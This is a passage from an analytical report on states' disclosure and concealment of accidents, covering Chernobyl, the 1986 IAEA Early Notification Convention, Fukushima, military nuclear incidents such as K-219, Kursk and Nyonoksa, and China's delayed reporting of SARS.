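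Some of the Soviet officials who denied the accident to Sweden may have believed what they said. Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, reminded the Politburo that only a small circle knew of the accident. RFE/RL's *Chernobyl a radioactive emergency alarm has come from Denmark* reports that Soviet nuclear officials said they knew of no incident. Some of them could have been outside that circle. A government that restricts news tightly enough can issue a false denial through an official who believes it.

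The evidence of deliberate concealment is much firmer for the period after the announcement, because officials wrote down what they wanted to hide. In May the deputy health minister ordered Ukrainian doctors to leave radiation out of the diagnosis for exposed patients who did not have acute radiation sickness. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) reports that in July Shcherbina told the Politburo that reactors of the Chernobyl type were "potentially dangerous" by design. Higginbotham describes a KGB list, circulated the day after that meeting, of 26 subjects to keep classified, starting with the true reasons for the accident.

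The Soviet government had failed to hide the accident, so it hid the cause, much as Macmillan had done. Its motives were practical as well as political. It relied on 14 similar reactors for over 60% of its nuclear electricity, according to *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

Secrecy also made people doubt the Soviet government even when it was accurate. American intelligence analysts dismissed its early death toll of two as "preposterous", but according to the National Security Archive, two was the correct number for the first day.

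### From voluntary guidelines to a treaty in five months

Governments had discussed early warning of nuclear accidents for years before Chernobyl. The United States made a proposal in 1981, and expert groups began work at the IAEA in 1982. By 1985 the agency had issued guidelines on which events to report, how to plan together and what information to exchange when radioactive material might cross a border. The guidelines were voluntary, and they had no visible effect in their one major test. The IAEA received no official notice of Chernobyl for two days.

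The guidelines did give the agency's staff material for a treaty. Australia made proposals in early May, and Gorbachev publicly called for an international safety regime on 14 May. The IAEA's board then decided on 21 May to convene a drafting meeting. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), and started from the staff's drafts. They produced one convention on notification and another on assistance. A special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted both and opened them for signature on 26 September, five months after the explosion (IAEA, 1986).

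The longest argument was over nuclear weapons. Most delegations wanted the duty to cover every kind of nuclear accident, and three of the five nuclear-armed states favored broad coverage, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not. The American expert said that until the day before the final meeting he had instructions to oppose even an indirect mention of weapons, for reasons of national security. India's expert replied that if weapons accidents were as unlikely as the nuclear-armed states claimed, those states would have almost nothing to report and no reason to object. The delegations compromised by making notification of weapons accidents voluntary, and several nuclear-armed states then declared that they would provide it.

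A less famous dispute concerned what should trigger the duty to notify. Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed that a state should have to notify others whenever a release had led it to take emergency measures to protect its own people. Under that rule, the evacuation of Pripyat would have obliged the Soviet Union to give notice on Sunday afternoon, more than a day before it did, without anyone having to estimate the danger to Sweden. Some experts objected that the proposal went beyond what the IAEA's board had asked for, and the meeting adopted the looser test of "radiological safety significance" for another state. The Dutch expert accepted this wording on the understanding that it implicitly covered an accident serious enough to require large protective measures at home. Italy refused to join the consensus on the trigger. GAO found that some governments still worried that the text would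 permit the same kind of delay as at Chernobyl.

The duty was easy to accept because a state would judge its own accidents, could keep quiet about weapons and could opt out of arbitration and the court. France went further and said that each state implicitly kept the right to withhold information that might endanger its national security. The American, Belgian and Brazilian experts all wanted the treaties not to require extra money.

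Refusing would have been more awkward, since governments that wanted to keep building reactors had to win back a frightened public. The Italian expert said it would be inadvisable to keep developing nuclear power without public support, and the Indonesian expert hoped the conventions would restore confidence in nuclear power. The timetable also discouraged states from holding out for stricter terms. Spain had repeatedly said it would not join a convention that left out weapons, and Iran had threatened to block the consensus, but both gave way on the last day.

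The Soviet government had its own reasons to promise notification. Its silence had not kept the accident secret, and had brought condemnation from the European Parliament and anger from governments across Western Europe. If Dobrynin was right that others would detect any large release, the Soviet Union gave up little secrecy by promising to announce one. This is an inference from what he told the Politburo about a single accident. The Soviet expert in Vienna did not give this reason.

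The absence of a penalty seems to have caused little controversy. In their statements at the final meeting, delegates complained about weapons, the vague trigger and the lack of rules on compensation, but not about the lack of a penalty for states that kept silent. So the negotiations cannot show whether governments would have accepted a duty with a penalty.

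## Civil nuclear accidents under the 1986 convention

Japan sent the IAEA more than 950 messages in the first twelve weeks of the Fukushima accident, the worst since Chernobyl. The IAEA (2011) reported to its governing board that Japan had provided this information under Article 3 of the Early Notification Convention, which covers accidents that a state may report but does not have to. Japan therefore did not formally invoke the binding duty in Article 2, even for an accident this severe.

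The list of information in Article 5 and the duty in Article 6 to answer an affected neighbor's questions apply only to states that report under Article 2. A state that reports under Article 3 can therefore leave information out without breaching either article.

### Why states rarely use the formal duty

Excluding Fukushima, the number of formal notices under Article 2 must be small, partly because few accidents send a dangerous amount of radiation across a border. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency observed in 2006 that a number of events had fallen outside the convention's strict scope. Some of the best-known radiation accidents of the period, such as those at Goiânia in Brazil and Samut Prakan in Thailand, involved discarded medical equipment and harmed people nearby.

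The wording also makes the duty easy to avoid. Stephen Burns, a former general counsel of the US nuclear regulator, reviews the criticism in a chapter of *Principles and Practice of International Nuclear Law* (2022). He cites the lawyer Carlton Stoiber, who complained of "weasel words" that let each state decide what to report. Burns also asks whether the Soviet Union would have reported Chernobyl if the convention had been in force. Moscow could perhaps have defended its silence on the first day, but hardly after it learned on Sunday that the reactor was damaged.

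In practice, states report through an IAEA system that operates whether or not they invoke the convention. The IAEA has a 24-hour emergency center, keeps a list of official contacts in each country and posts their messages on a restricted website. It also runs exercises, including one in 2005 that simulated a serious emergency at the Cernavoda plant in Romania. Officials can send a message without first deciding that the accident endangers a neighbor. This probably leads states to share more information, but it also makes it hard to tell whether a state is reporting voluntarily or because the convention requires it.

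The European Community's own warning system, ECURIE, dates from 1987 and has a better trigger for notification than the convention. According to *Principles and Practice of International Nuclear Law*, ECURIE members must promptly notify the European Commission when they decide on measures to protect their population, and the Commission passes the notice on. This trigger is better because anyone can check whether a government has ordered an evacuation. Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed much the same test in Vienna without success.

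### Fukushima: the first day

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant with six reactors on Japan's northeast coast. The three reactors in operation shut down automatically. But their cores still produced heat, and some of the equipment that removed it needed electricity (Burns 2012, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*).

The timeline below combines the IAEA's report with the American Nuclear Society's *Fukushima Appendix H* and *IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre*, a set of slides by the center's head, Buglova. Japan is nine hours ahead of UTC.

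| Time (UTC) | What happened on 11 March |
|---|---|
| 05:46 | The earthquake strikes |
| 06:37 | The plant loses all AC power |
| 06:42 | The plant's operator notifies the authorities of the power loss; separately, an IAEA specialist alerts the emergency center to the earthquake |
| 07:21 | The IAEA telephones Japan's nuclear regulator |
| 08:45 | The IAEA receives a message from Japan that mentions only another plant, Onagawa |
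| 09:39 | The IAEA asks weather centers to model a possible release from Fukushima Daiichi |
| 09:45 | A second message from Japan names Fukushima Daiichi |
| 10:39 | The IAEA faxes Japan to ask for details |

The internal delay was about five minutes, and the disclosure delay was about three hours, compared with roughly 40 hours at Chernobyl. Three hours is an upper limit, because Japanese officials may have mentioned the plant by telephone before they named it in writing. The IAEA's timeline also gives inconsistent times for the first message, listing it as published at 08:06 but received at 08:45. Neither problem changes the verdict much, because "forthwith" sets no fixed deadline and a government dealing with a disaster that killed more than 15,000 people could reasonably defend a three-hour delay.

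The IAEA telephoned Japan's regulator without waiting for written notice, offered help and asked about the safety of nuclear sites. It already knew about the earthquake, so Japan could not conceal that something might be wrong. The events of the first day are therefore good evidence that the reporting system worked, but they do little to show whether Japan would have disclosed an accident that nobody else could see.

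At 16:55 UTC the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update* (2011) reported that Japan had ordered people within three kilometers of the plant to leave. Japanese authorities said no radiation had escaped so far. They may well have believed this, but the convention also covers a release that is likely, and the evacuation suggests that the government thought one was possible. Under the European rule, the order alone would have required a notice.

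Reporting of visible events became faster. A hydrogen explosion occurred at Unit 3 at 11:01 a.m. Japan time on 14 March, according to the IAEA, which sent confirmation to all its official contacts 44 minutes later.

### Fukushima: how bad it was

Other governments had more trouble learning how serious the accident was. The IAEA's regular status reports first included radiation levels on and around the site on 16 March, five days after the earthquake, and measurements in food and water on 20 March. Director General Yukiya Amano flew to Tokyo on 17 March and pressed for openness and timely official information. Prime Minister Naoto Kan promised to improve how Japan collected data and sent it abroad. The IAEA also stationed liaison officers in Tokyo to improve communication with the regulator, which suggests that the many messages it had received had not met its needs.

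The American government made its own assessment and on 16 March advised US citizens to leave the area within 50 miles (80 kilometers) of the plant. Burns puts the furthest extent of Japan's evacuation zone at 30 kilometers. Even with better information, the two governments might have chosen different distances. Experts disagreed at the time about whether the pool of used fuel at Unit 4 had lost much of its water, and an explosion there led some to believe the fuel was overheating. Later analysis traced the explosion to gas that had flowed back from Unit 3.

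Critics of Japan's openness usually point to four other episodes, which look different when one reads them against the text of the convention.

Japan did not raise its rating of the accident from level 5 to level 7, the top of the international scale and the same as Chernobyl, until 12 April. The convention does not require a rating, and the IAEA describes the scale as a simple tool for informing the public. The nearest duty is to describe the release, including its quantity, "as far as is practicable and appropriate". A government that delayed the rating would therefore have complied if it promptly sent its measurements, but withholding a usable estimate of the release would have been a breach, at least if Article 2 applied.

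The plant's operator, TEPCO, spoke of damage to the reactor cores and did not acknowledge meltdowns until May. A panel appointed by the company found in 2016 that its president had told staff not to use the word "meltdown". The damage had begun well before May. Burns reports that Unit 1 lost adequate cooling within hours, Unit 3 within 36 hours and Unit 2 within 71. Article 5 requires states to report the "assumed or established" cause of an accident and its foreseeable development, so a state cannot wait for proof before reporting a serious suspicion. But the duty binds the Japanese government, not TEPCO. The government could have met it by sending accurate readings and its own forecast, whatever the company said at press conferences.

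Japan's government also had computer forecasts of where radioactive material might travel. Officials gave them to the US military on 14 March but did not begin publishing them until 23 March, by which time some evacuees had fled into areas with heavy fallout. The forecasts assumed the size of the release because the instruments meant to measure it had failed, so they were more useful for predicting direction than dose. Withholding them from the Japanese public was arguably the worst of the four failures, but it did not breach the convention, which covers a government's duties to other states, not to its own citizens. Article 5 does list the predicted behavior of a release among the information owed to affected states, and giving the forecasts to the US military would not have fulfilled that duty toward the others.

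In early April TEPCO discharged thousands of tons of mildly contaminated water into the sea to make room for far more radioactive water. South Korea complained that it had not been properly warned. The convention does not require a state to consult its neighbors before a deliberate discharge, but if Article 2 applied, a planned release would belong in the information about how the accident was likely to develop. A neighbor with a fishing fleet needs that information before the discharge begins.

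Japan treated its reports as voluntary, but Article 2 of the convention probably applied. The convention covers releases that *could* matter to another state, and with three reactors out of control in the first week, nobody could have safely ruled that out. In support of Japan's position, most of the fallout landed in Japan or the Pacific, and radiation levels abroad were low. If Article 2 did apply, Japan met the duty to give prompt notice better than the duty to explain how serious the accident was.

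### Tomsk-7 and Tokaimura

Two smaller accidents show how governments behaved when the binding duty probably did not apply.

In April 1993 a tank of radioactive solution exploded at a reprocessing plant in Tomsk-7, a closed Siberian city that had produced plutonium for Soviet weapons. The site's military role did not necessarily exempt it from the convention's duty to notify, since the NEA reads the nuclear-armed states' acceptance of that duty as implicitly covering their military nuclear facilities. But the contamination stayed far from any border, so Russia could treat notice as voluntary. It made the accident public within about a day and later let IAEA experts visit.

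Russia's handling of the 1993 accident contrasts sharply with Moscow's decades of denial about Kyshtym, though both accidents involved an exploding tank at a secret plutonium site. By 1993 Russia had joined the convention, but it also had a much freer press and a government that wanted Western help, and this comparison alone cannot show how much each contributed.

In September 1999, workers at Tokaimura in Japan poured too much enriched uranium solution into a tank and set off a nuclear chain reaction. Two of them died. The convention had been in force for Japan since July 1987, according to the IAEA's *Country Factsheets Japan*, but very little radioactive material escaped and no other country was in danger. The authorities still evacuated nearby residents and told some 300,000 people to stay indoors. Measures on that scale would frighten any neighboring country that heard of them on the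 news, but the convention did not require Japan to explain them to anyone. Japan disclosed the accident the same day, but the shortcut that caused it, which the company had adopted without its regulator's approval, had been hidden.

### Nuclear sites in war

The convention makes no exception for war. In *Playing with Fire at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*, Novotná and Handrlica conclude that the convention would cover a release caused by a military attack. Zaporizhzhia, in southeastern Ukraine, is the largest nuclear plant in Europe. Russian forces seized it in March 2022, and Russia's state nuclear company later took over its operation.

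The convention does not specify who must report an accident at an occupied plant. Article 1 refers to facilities of a state or of persons "under its jurisdiction or control". The Zaporizhzhia plant is legally Ukrainian, but Russia controls it. Novotná and Handrlica argue that Russia would have to give notice first, because the state in control can find out fastest what has happened. For the same reason, they think Ukraine's separate agreement with Slovakia cannot oblige Ukraine to report accidents on territory it does not control.

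This reading is practical, but it leaves Slovakia dependent on Russia, which has an obvious motive to blame Ukraine or play down the damage. Requiring notice from both states would be safer, since Ukraine might still learn something from its own monitors or from staff at the plant. A Russian notice would not have to imply that the plant belongs to Russia, because a state can control a plant without having legal title to it.

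The Zaporizhzhia plant has had no major radioactive release so far, so the binding duty to notify remains untested there. Ukraine and Russia have nevertheless kept reporting to the IAEA. When fighting caused a fire at the site in March 2022, Ukraine's regulator told the agency that radiation levels had not changed. Russia has sent its own accounts of attacks on the plant, and each side routinely blames the other for them. In wartime, reporting an attack can help a government make its case abroad, so these reports are not strong evidence that either government would admit its own mistake.

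IAEA inspectors have provided a partial check. They first visited in September 2022, and the agency then documented shelling damage and the dangers of having troops inside the plant. It has kept staff there since, and in April 2024 it reported a drone attack on the site. Their presence makes it harder to hide an accident, though they need Russian permission to move around.

Iran also reported the facts that were least damaging to disclose. After Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran told the IAEA that radiation levels outside them had not risen. The report was useful to its neighbors and calmed its own population. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer verify the condition of the sites or the location of Iran's enriched uranium. The Early Notification Convention does not require a state to account for its uranium,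 which separate inspection agreements cover. A government can therefore report truthfully on safety while concealing what its rivals most want to know.

### What democracies and autocracies conceal

Autocracies have more often tried to hide nuclear accidents, while democracies have more often disclosed them but obscured their severity or cause. The Soviet Union kept quiet about Kyshtym and, at first, about Chernobyl, and Russia has never accepted responsibility for the ruthenium cloud that crossed Europe in 2017. Britain disclosed the Windscale fire but withheld much of the explanation. Japan reported Fukushima within hours, but the plant's operator avoided the word "meltdown".

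There are exceptions on both sides. Britain also covered up a smaller leak at Windscale, and the Soviet government hid the cause of the Chernobyl accident once it could no longer hide the explosion. Russia was fairly open about the accident at Tomsk-7, which happened when its press was freer than before or since.

The difference may depend less on honesty than on what a government can conceal. Soviet officials could empty villages around Kyshtym in secret, but Japan could not have evacuated towns around Fukushima without its newspapers noticing. In either system, the severity and cause of an accident are easier to hide than the accident itself, because outsiders usually need measurements from inside the plant to challenge the official account. The convention is also weakest on these points. Other governments can easily tell whether a state has reported the time and place of an accident, but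 they will struggle to prove that it could have given a better estimate of the release.

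## Military accidents, where notice is mostly voluntary

States have few binding duties to report military accidents, and the Early Notification Convention leaves notice of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary. The five recognized nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) said in 1986 that they would report such accidents anyway. According to the declarations circulated by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Britain stated when it signed that it "would in practice notify" the agency and affected states of an accident to military equipment that had, or might have, the cross-border consequences described in Article 1. In a note that November, China's Resident Representative to the IAEA (1986) confirmed that China would voluntarily report accidents that might have radiological effects across a border. Because both promises are limited to cross-border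 effects, they would not cover a bomb that sinks intact or burns far from any border.

India regretted that the convention left weapons out, and said it was signing because of the five powers' "solemn assurance". It added that it gave public declarations the same weight as other international commitments. That view has some legal support, since the International Court of Justice held in 1974 that France was bound by its public statements about ending atmospheric nuclear tests. But Britain's phrase "would in practice" sounds more like a description of policy than an acceptance of a duty.

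### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

The United States and the Soviet Union had already signed a binding bilateral agreement on 30 September 1971. It requires each to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The state whose weapon is involved must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. Because the duty to notify applies only to incidents that could create a risk of nuclear war, it would not cover an accident that contaminated a Soviet village but posed no such risk.

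In 1976 the two governments agreed on coded messages to save time on the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977) reproduces the protocol, which covers six situations:

| Code | Situation |
|---|---|
| ATOM 111 | An accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident may involve a nuclear detonation |
| ATOM 222 | Missile warning systems detect unidentified objects |
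| ATOM 333 | Something interferes with the warning systems or their communications |
| ATOM 444 | A missile without a nuclear warhead goes astray and might look like an attack |
| ATOM 555 | An unexplained nuclear incident occurs and the sender wants the other side to explain |
| ATOM 666 | An unexplained nuclear incident occurs and the sender wants to prevent a misunderstanding of its own actions |

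Each code stood for a full text that both sides already held, so nobody had to draft or translate a first message during an emergency. For the last three situations, the sender judges whether a message is warranted.

No public record shows that either government ever sent one of these codes. That is weak evidence that they never did because, according to the Department of Defense, former presidents had chosen not to release information about their use of the hotline, except for the exchanges during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war.

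An American false alarm shows how much the agreement left to the notifying state's discretion. On 9 November 1979, a test tape simulating a missile attack sent false data from the US air defense headquarters to other commands. They identified it as false in less than six minutes, but a few air defense aircraft had already taken off, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979). Within a week, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter. In the message, which the State Department later published, Brezhnev cited "reports" of the alarm, so he had probably not heard about it from Washington. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* quotes him as calling the error "fraught with a tremendous danger".

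In the telegram, the department told American diplomats to brief NATO allies, partly because it feared Moscow would exploit the incident before a vote on new missiles in Europe. The telegram mentions no American notice to Moscow. The United States probably did not break the 1971 agreement, since its sensors had detected no real objects and the alarm was over almost at once. But Soviet commanders who saw the aircraft take off would not have known the alarm was false.

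### K-219: a prompt warning, carefully worded

On Friday 3 October 1986, an explosion in a missile tube set fire to K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying 16 nuclear-armed missiles in the Atlantic near Bermuda. Three sailors died in the blast and fire. The National Security Archive (2016) dates Moscow's notice to the United States to the same day, but Reagan (1986), in *Diary Entry*, recorded a message from Gorbachev on Saturday, and The Harvard Crimson (1986) also gives Saturday. Disclosure therefore took about a day, compared with almost 68 hours at Chernobyl five months earlier. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported that the message arrived two hours before TASS announced the fire.

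When Gorbachev told the Americans that a Soviet missile submarine was burning off their coast, Reagan wrote, "Seems Chernobyl had an effect." The Reykjavik summit was also a week away, and Gorbachev had little to gain from letting the Americans find the submarine themselves.

The submarine sank on 6 October. At that day's session of the Politburo (1986), Gorbachev said the quick notice had been worthwhile because Reagan had thanked him and offered help. He proposed informing the Americans, the IAEA, the socialist countries and the Soviet public of the sinking as well, and his colleagues agreed. The record does not mention the 1971 agreement.

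Secrecy would have been hard to maintain anyway, because the Americans were watching the evacuation. It would also have protected little. The navy's commander, Vladimir Chernavin, told the meeting that the submarine was an older design with no new secrets, although the Americans might be interested in the punch cards still in a safe aboard.

The leaders were less open about the possible contamination. Chernavin expected the warheads to corrode and release radioactivity slowly, without it reaching the surface. Gorbachev first suggested saying that experts expected some contamination at great depth, but by the end of the discussion he wanted the message to say there was no threat of nuclear contamination. He also wanted it to mention further Soviet measures at the site, to deter the Americans from raising the wreck. So a prompt notice could be partly untrue and also help protect military secrets.

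Moscow gave notice again in April 1989, when another nuclear submarine, the Komsomolets, caught fire and sank in the Norwegian Sea. Gorbachev wrote to the leaders of Norway, Britain and the United States, and the Soviet government told the IAEA early the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Sub Radiation Peril, Soviets Say*. No summit was imminent this time, which suggests that Moscow kept giving notice after the first political reward for doing so had passed. But The Washington Post reported that Norway, the nearest country, received its message about 18 hours after the fire began and more than an hour after Britain did. A Norwegian spokesman called the Soviet information "accurate but scant".

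### The Kursk: explosions that others recorded but did not recognize

The Russian navy was slower to disclose the loss of the Kursk, a nuclear-powered submarine that sank during an exercise in the Barents Sea on Saturday 12 August 2000. All 118 people aboard died. The fleet declared an emergency late that night and found the wreck on Sunday, but the navy announced the accident only on Monday and said it had happened on Sunday. The Independent reported that naval spokesmen corrected the date midweek without explanation.

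Marine Link's *Explosions Recorded Where Sub Sank* (2000) reports that a Norwegian seismic institute had recorded two explosions on the Saturday, the larger equivalent to one or two tons of TNT. Ringdal, Kværna and Paulsen (2000), who worked at the institute, note that a station on Russia's own Kola Peninsula also made useful recordings. But the Norwegian scientists did not at first connect the signals with a submarine. On Saturday and Sunday, the crew of a Norwegian research ship nearby saw what looked like a rescue drill, yet Norway's defense ministry learned of the accident only from the Russian navy's announcement (Kudrik 2000). The recordings made the navy's false date and its talk of a collision with a foreign submarine harder to sustain, but they therefore did not force it to disclose the accident.

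Britain and Norway offered to help with the rescue. Russia accepted only on 16 August, after several failed attempts of its own, and Norwegian divers opened the rear hatch on 21 August. Russian investigators later concluded that the 23 men who survived the explosions died within hours, so the delay probably caused no deaths, but the navy could not have known that when it turned the offers down.

Russia broke no clear duty to notify. The reactors shut down and no significant radiation escaped, so the accident did not meet the convention's threshold for notification. It would not have met the threshold in Britain's or China's 1986 declaration either.

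### Nyonoksa: a legal case for silence

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear company, Rosatom. The defense ministry attributed the explosion to a liquid-fuel rocket engine and said radiation was normal. Officials in the nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a brief rise in radiation, then removed the notice from their website. Two days later Rosatom acknowledged that the work had involved a radioactive power source, and on 13 August Russia's weather service said radiation in the city had briefly reached 4 to 16 times the usual level.

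Within days of the accident, four Russian stations stopped sending data to the international organization that monitors for nuclear tests, two on 10 August and two on 13 August. Russia replied that sending the data was voluntary and that the accident was outside the organization's remit. Both claims had some basis, since the nuclear test ban treaty had not entered into force and the explosion was not a weapons test. But interruptions at four stations so soon after a radioactive accident are unlikely to be a coincidence. At least two of the stations later resumed transmission.

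The US government concluded that a nuclear reaction had occurred while a Russian crew was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea. If so, the missile's reactor arguably counted as a reactor "wherever located" under the convention. Russia could still argue that the release had no safety significance for another state. Norway detected a trace of radioactive iodine that week but could not link it to the explosion, and nobody showed that the accident had endangered people abroad. As with civil accidents, outsiders lacked the site measurements needed to check whether it had.

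### A missile fired into Pakistan

On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead, flew about 124 kilometers into the country and came down near Mian Channu without killing anyone. Pakistan's air force tracked it, and a military spokesman publicly described the flight the next day. India acknowledged the launch on 11 March, blaming a technical malfunction during maintenance. Pakistan complained that India had not warned it, although the two armies had a hotline.

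India and Pakistan had several agreements that came close to covering the accident:

- Their 2005 agreement on missile tests covers planned flights of ballistic missiles. This was an unplanned flight of a cruise missile.
- Their 2007 agreement on accidents covers nuclear weapons. This missile had no warhead, and India classed it as conventional. The agreement's latest known five-year extension had also run out in February 2022, so it may no longer have been in force.
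- A 1991 agreement on airspace violations deals with aircraft.

The closest match was a memorandum the two governments signed in Lahore in 1999, which calls for immediate notice of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that could create a risk of radioactive fallout or nuclear war. India could argue that an unarmed missile created neither risk. But Pakistan had no way to know that evening that the missile was unarmed or that India had fired it by mistake. That uncertainty created the danger, but the decision to send a notice depended on India's own knowledge of the launch.

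American and Soviet negotiators had foreseen this problem in 1976 and agreed on a code, ATOM 444, for a stray missile without a nuclear warhead that the other side might mistake for an attack. An equivalent code would have given an Indian officer a ready-made message, though India would still have had to decide to send it.

It is unclear who in India caused the delay. The unit that fired the missile almost certainly noticed the launch, but no public record shows when ministers learned of it. The two days may therefore include time the news took to reach ministers as well as time they took to disclose it.

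### Military secrecy or political system

Military secrecy could explain these silences better than the type of government does, since democracies have hidden military accidents too. In 1965 an American aircraft carrying a hydrogen bomb rolled off the carrier Ticonderoga into the Pacific. The Pentagon acknowledged the loss in 1981, but placed it more than 500 miles from land. The public did not learn until 1989 that the bomb had sunk about 80 miles from a Japanese island.

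Russian secrecy about nuclear weapons also outlasted the Soviet system. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, found almost no documents on such accidents and relied largely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. In 1977 a nuclear-armed missile exploded while a crew was loading it onto a submarine in Kamchatka, and the warhead landed in the water. In 2011 the submarine Ekaterinburg caught fire in dry dock. It may have had 64 warheads aboard, but Russia has never confirmed this. Podvig argues that secrecy also limits what the armed forces can learn from accidents.

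Moscow disclosed the fire on K-219, a nuclear-armed submarine, faster than it disclosed the explosion at Chernobyl, a civilian power plant. If military secrecy determined how quickly states disclose accidents, Moscow should have disclosed Chernobyl faster. The United States also volunteered a military secret on 11 September 2001. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) describes how Washington used a line built for arms control messages to tell Moscow that it had raised the alert level of its forces and that this was not directed at Russia. No agreement specifically required that message.

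In both cases, the state that gave notice had more to fear from a misunderstanding than from disclosure. Gorbachev also wanted a successful summit. The Kursk and Nyonoksa accidents carried less risk of provoking a rival, and silence protected the navy's reputation after the Kursk and a secret weapon after Nyonoksa. Secrecy therefore seems to keep states silent unless a warning serves their leaders' immediate interests.

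India's conduct fits this explanation poorly. Its missile flew into a nuclear-armed rival's territory, creating an obvious danger of misunderstanding, yet India gave no prompt warning. Perhaps officers were slow to admit the mistake to their superiors, or ministers wanted to establish the facts first.

The political system may matter more after the first few days. India's defense minister addressed the accident in parliament within a week, and the air force dismissed three officers that August. Russia has still not published a full account of what exploded at Nyonoksa.

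## How delay builds up inside a state: SARS and COVID-19 in China

In both the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003 and the COVID-19 outbreak of 2019 and 2020, part of the delay arose before China's national government had anything to decide. Reporters and official reviews have dated many of the steps by which news of each outbreak passed from hospital wards to Beijing and then to WHO, so the record is much fuller than it is for India's stray missile.

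### Why bad news slows down on its way up

Chinese local officials depend on their superiors for promotion. A political analysis in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004) argues that officials at all levels distorted the information they passed up because any mishap in their area might count against them. Officials in other countries do this too, but in a democracy citizens' groups can check up on them and expose what they leave out. Chinese leaders have fewer such checks on what they are told, so they can warn others late without having decided to hide anything.

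Short waits at each level add up. Suppose doctors in a rural county find 125 people with an unexplained pneumonia, and the number doubles every four days. The county, city, province and national ministry each wait three days before passing the news on, perhaps to repeat a test or let a holiday go by. The county, city and province also each leave out one case in five because those patients have no laboratory result yet.

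| Level | Hears on | Passes the news on | Cases it reports | Actual cases by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| County | Day 0 | Day 3 | 100 | About 210 |
| City | Day 3 | Day 6 | 80 | About 350 |
| Province | Day 6 | Day 9 | 64 | About 600 |
| Ministry | Day 9 | Day 12 | 64 | 1,000 |

WHO hears of 64 cases on day 12, when there are 1,000, although nobody has waited longer than three days or invented a number. Nine of the 12 days are internal delay and three are disclosure delay. An honest minister who wrote to WHO within an hour of receiving the count would still be nine days late and would understate the outbreak by a factor of nine.

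The example assumes that every level passes the news on. In 2003 Chinese officials often had reasons not to. Local governments controlled the staff and budgets of local health bureaus, so the health ministry's instructions to the provinces were closer to advice than orders. The army ran its own hospitals. Officials who wanted to avoid responsibility could pass a decision up to a few leaders, who had limited time and cared more about economic growth than disease.

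### SARS: how 87 days passed

The earliest known SARS patient fell ill in mid-November 2002 in Foshan, a city in the southern province of Guangdong. According to the Institute of Medicine, health staff in the province noticed a "strange disease" by mid-December, and a team of experts examined patients in another city on 2 January. The health ministry's experts reached the provincial capital, Guangzhou, on 20 January. On 27 January, they and their provincial colleagues sent a report marked top secret. Nobody with the authority to open it was available for three days. The province then sent a bulletin to its hospitals, but most staff had left for the Lunar New Year holiday.

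Under the rules on state secrets, news of an infectious disease was secret until the ministry, or a body it had authorized, announced it. A doctor in Guangzhou who warned a colleague in Hong Kong would have risked prosecution. Provinces needed the ministry's permission to publicize an epidemic. This kind of pneumonia was also not on the list of diseases that local officials had to report, so a cautious official could keep quiet without breaking the law.

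Residents of Guangzhou began texting each other about a "deadly flu" on 8 February. Two days later, WHO's Beijing office received an email about a contagious disease that had supposedly killed more than 100 people in Guangdong. The province acknowledged 305 cases at a press conference on 11 February. According to the Institute of Medicine, the ministry informed WHO slightly earlier, around 7 February.

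These dates allow a rough division of the 87 days between the first case and China's notice of 11 February:

- About 29 days passed before health staff suspected anything unusual.
- Internal delay took up to 36 days, from mid-December until 20 January, by which time the ministry must have known.
- Disclosure delay took the remaining 22 days, or 18 if the ministry wrote to WHO on 7 February.

If the ministry learned of the disease before it sent its experts, Beijing bears more of the blame. Ignorance also contributed to the delay. The top-secret report did not mention that the disease was highly contagious, and on 18 February the chief virologist of the national disease control center wrongly attributed the disease to chlamydia, a bacterium, after examining two samples.

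The February announcement did not end the secrecy. Guangzhou's government declared the disease under control, the provincial propaganda bureau stopped news coverage again on 23 February, and the authorities told WHO little until early April. By March the disease was spreading in Beijing, where the national legislature was about to meet and install a new government. City officials hid the scale of the outbreak from the party leadership as well as the public. On 2 April the prime minister, Wen Jiabao, chaired a cabinet meeting that declared SARS "under effective control" on the basis of a health ministry briefing.

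The official numbers were far too low. The health minister, Zhang Wenkang, reported 12 cases in Beijing on 3 April, and his deputy, Ma Xiaowei, reported 22 on 9 April, according to the Hoover Institution. Also on 9 April, Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at a military hospital, said publicly that he knew of at least 120 cases in three military hospitals alone. Jiang had emailed two television stations to accuse the minister of lying, and Time magazine ran the story after neither station used it.

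Zhang may not have known the true figure, since the military hospitals withheld their numbers from the ministry until mid-April. But some officials had also wanted to keep the total secret, according to an expert named Zeng, who lectured the country's leaders on the epidemic that April. Zeng recalled this in *The Hot Zone* (2013), a look back at the outbreak in the official magazine Beijing Review, adding that the authorities had an accurate total for Guangdong but none for Beijing.

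By then WHO had advised travelers to avoid Hong Kong and Guangdong, and foreign newspapers were attacking the cover-up. On 17 April the party's top committee demanded honest reporting. Three days later the leadership removed Zhang and the mayor of Beijing, Meng Xuenong. By the end of May it had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials. China's leaders also apologized for their failures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *SARS, Avian Flu, and Other Challenges*.

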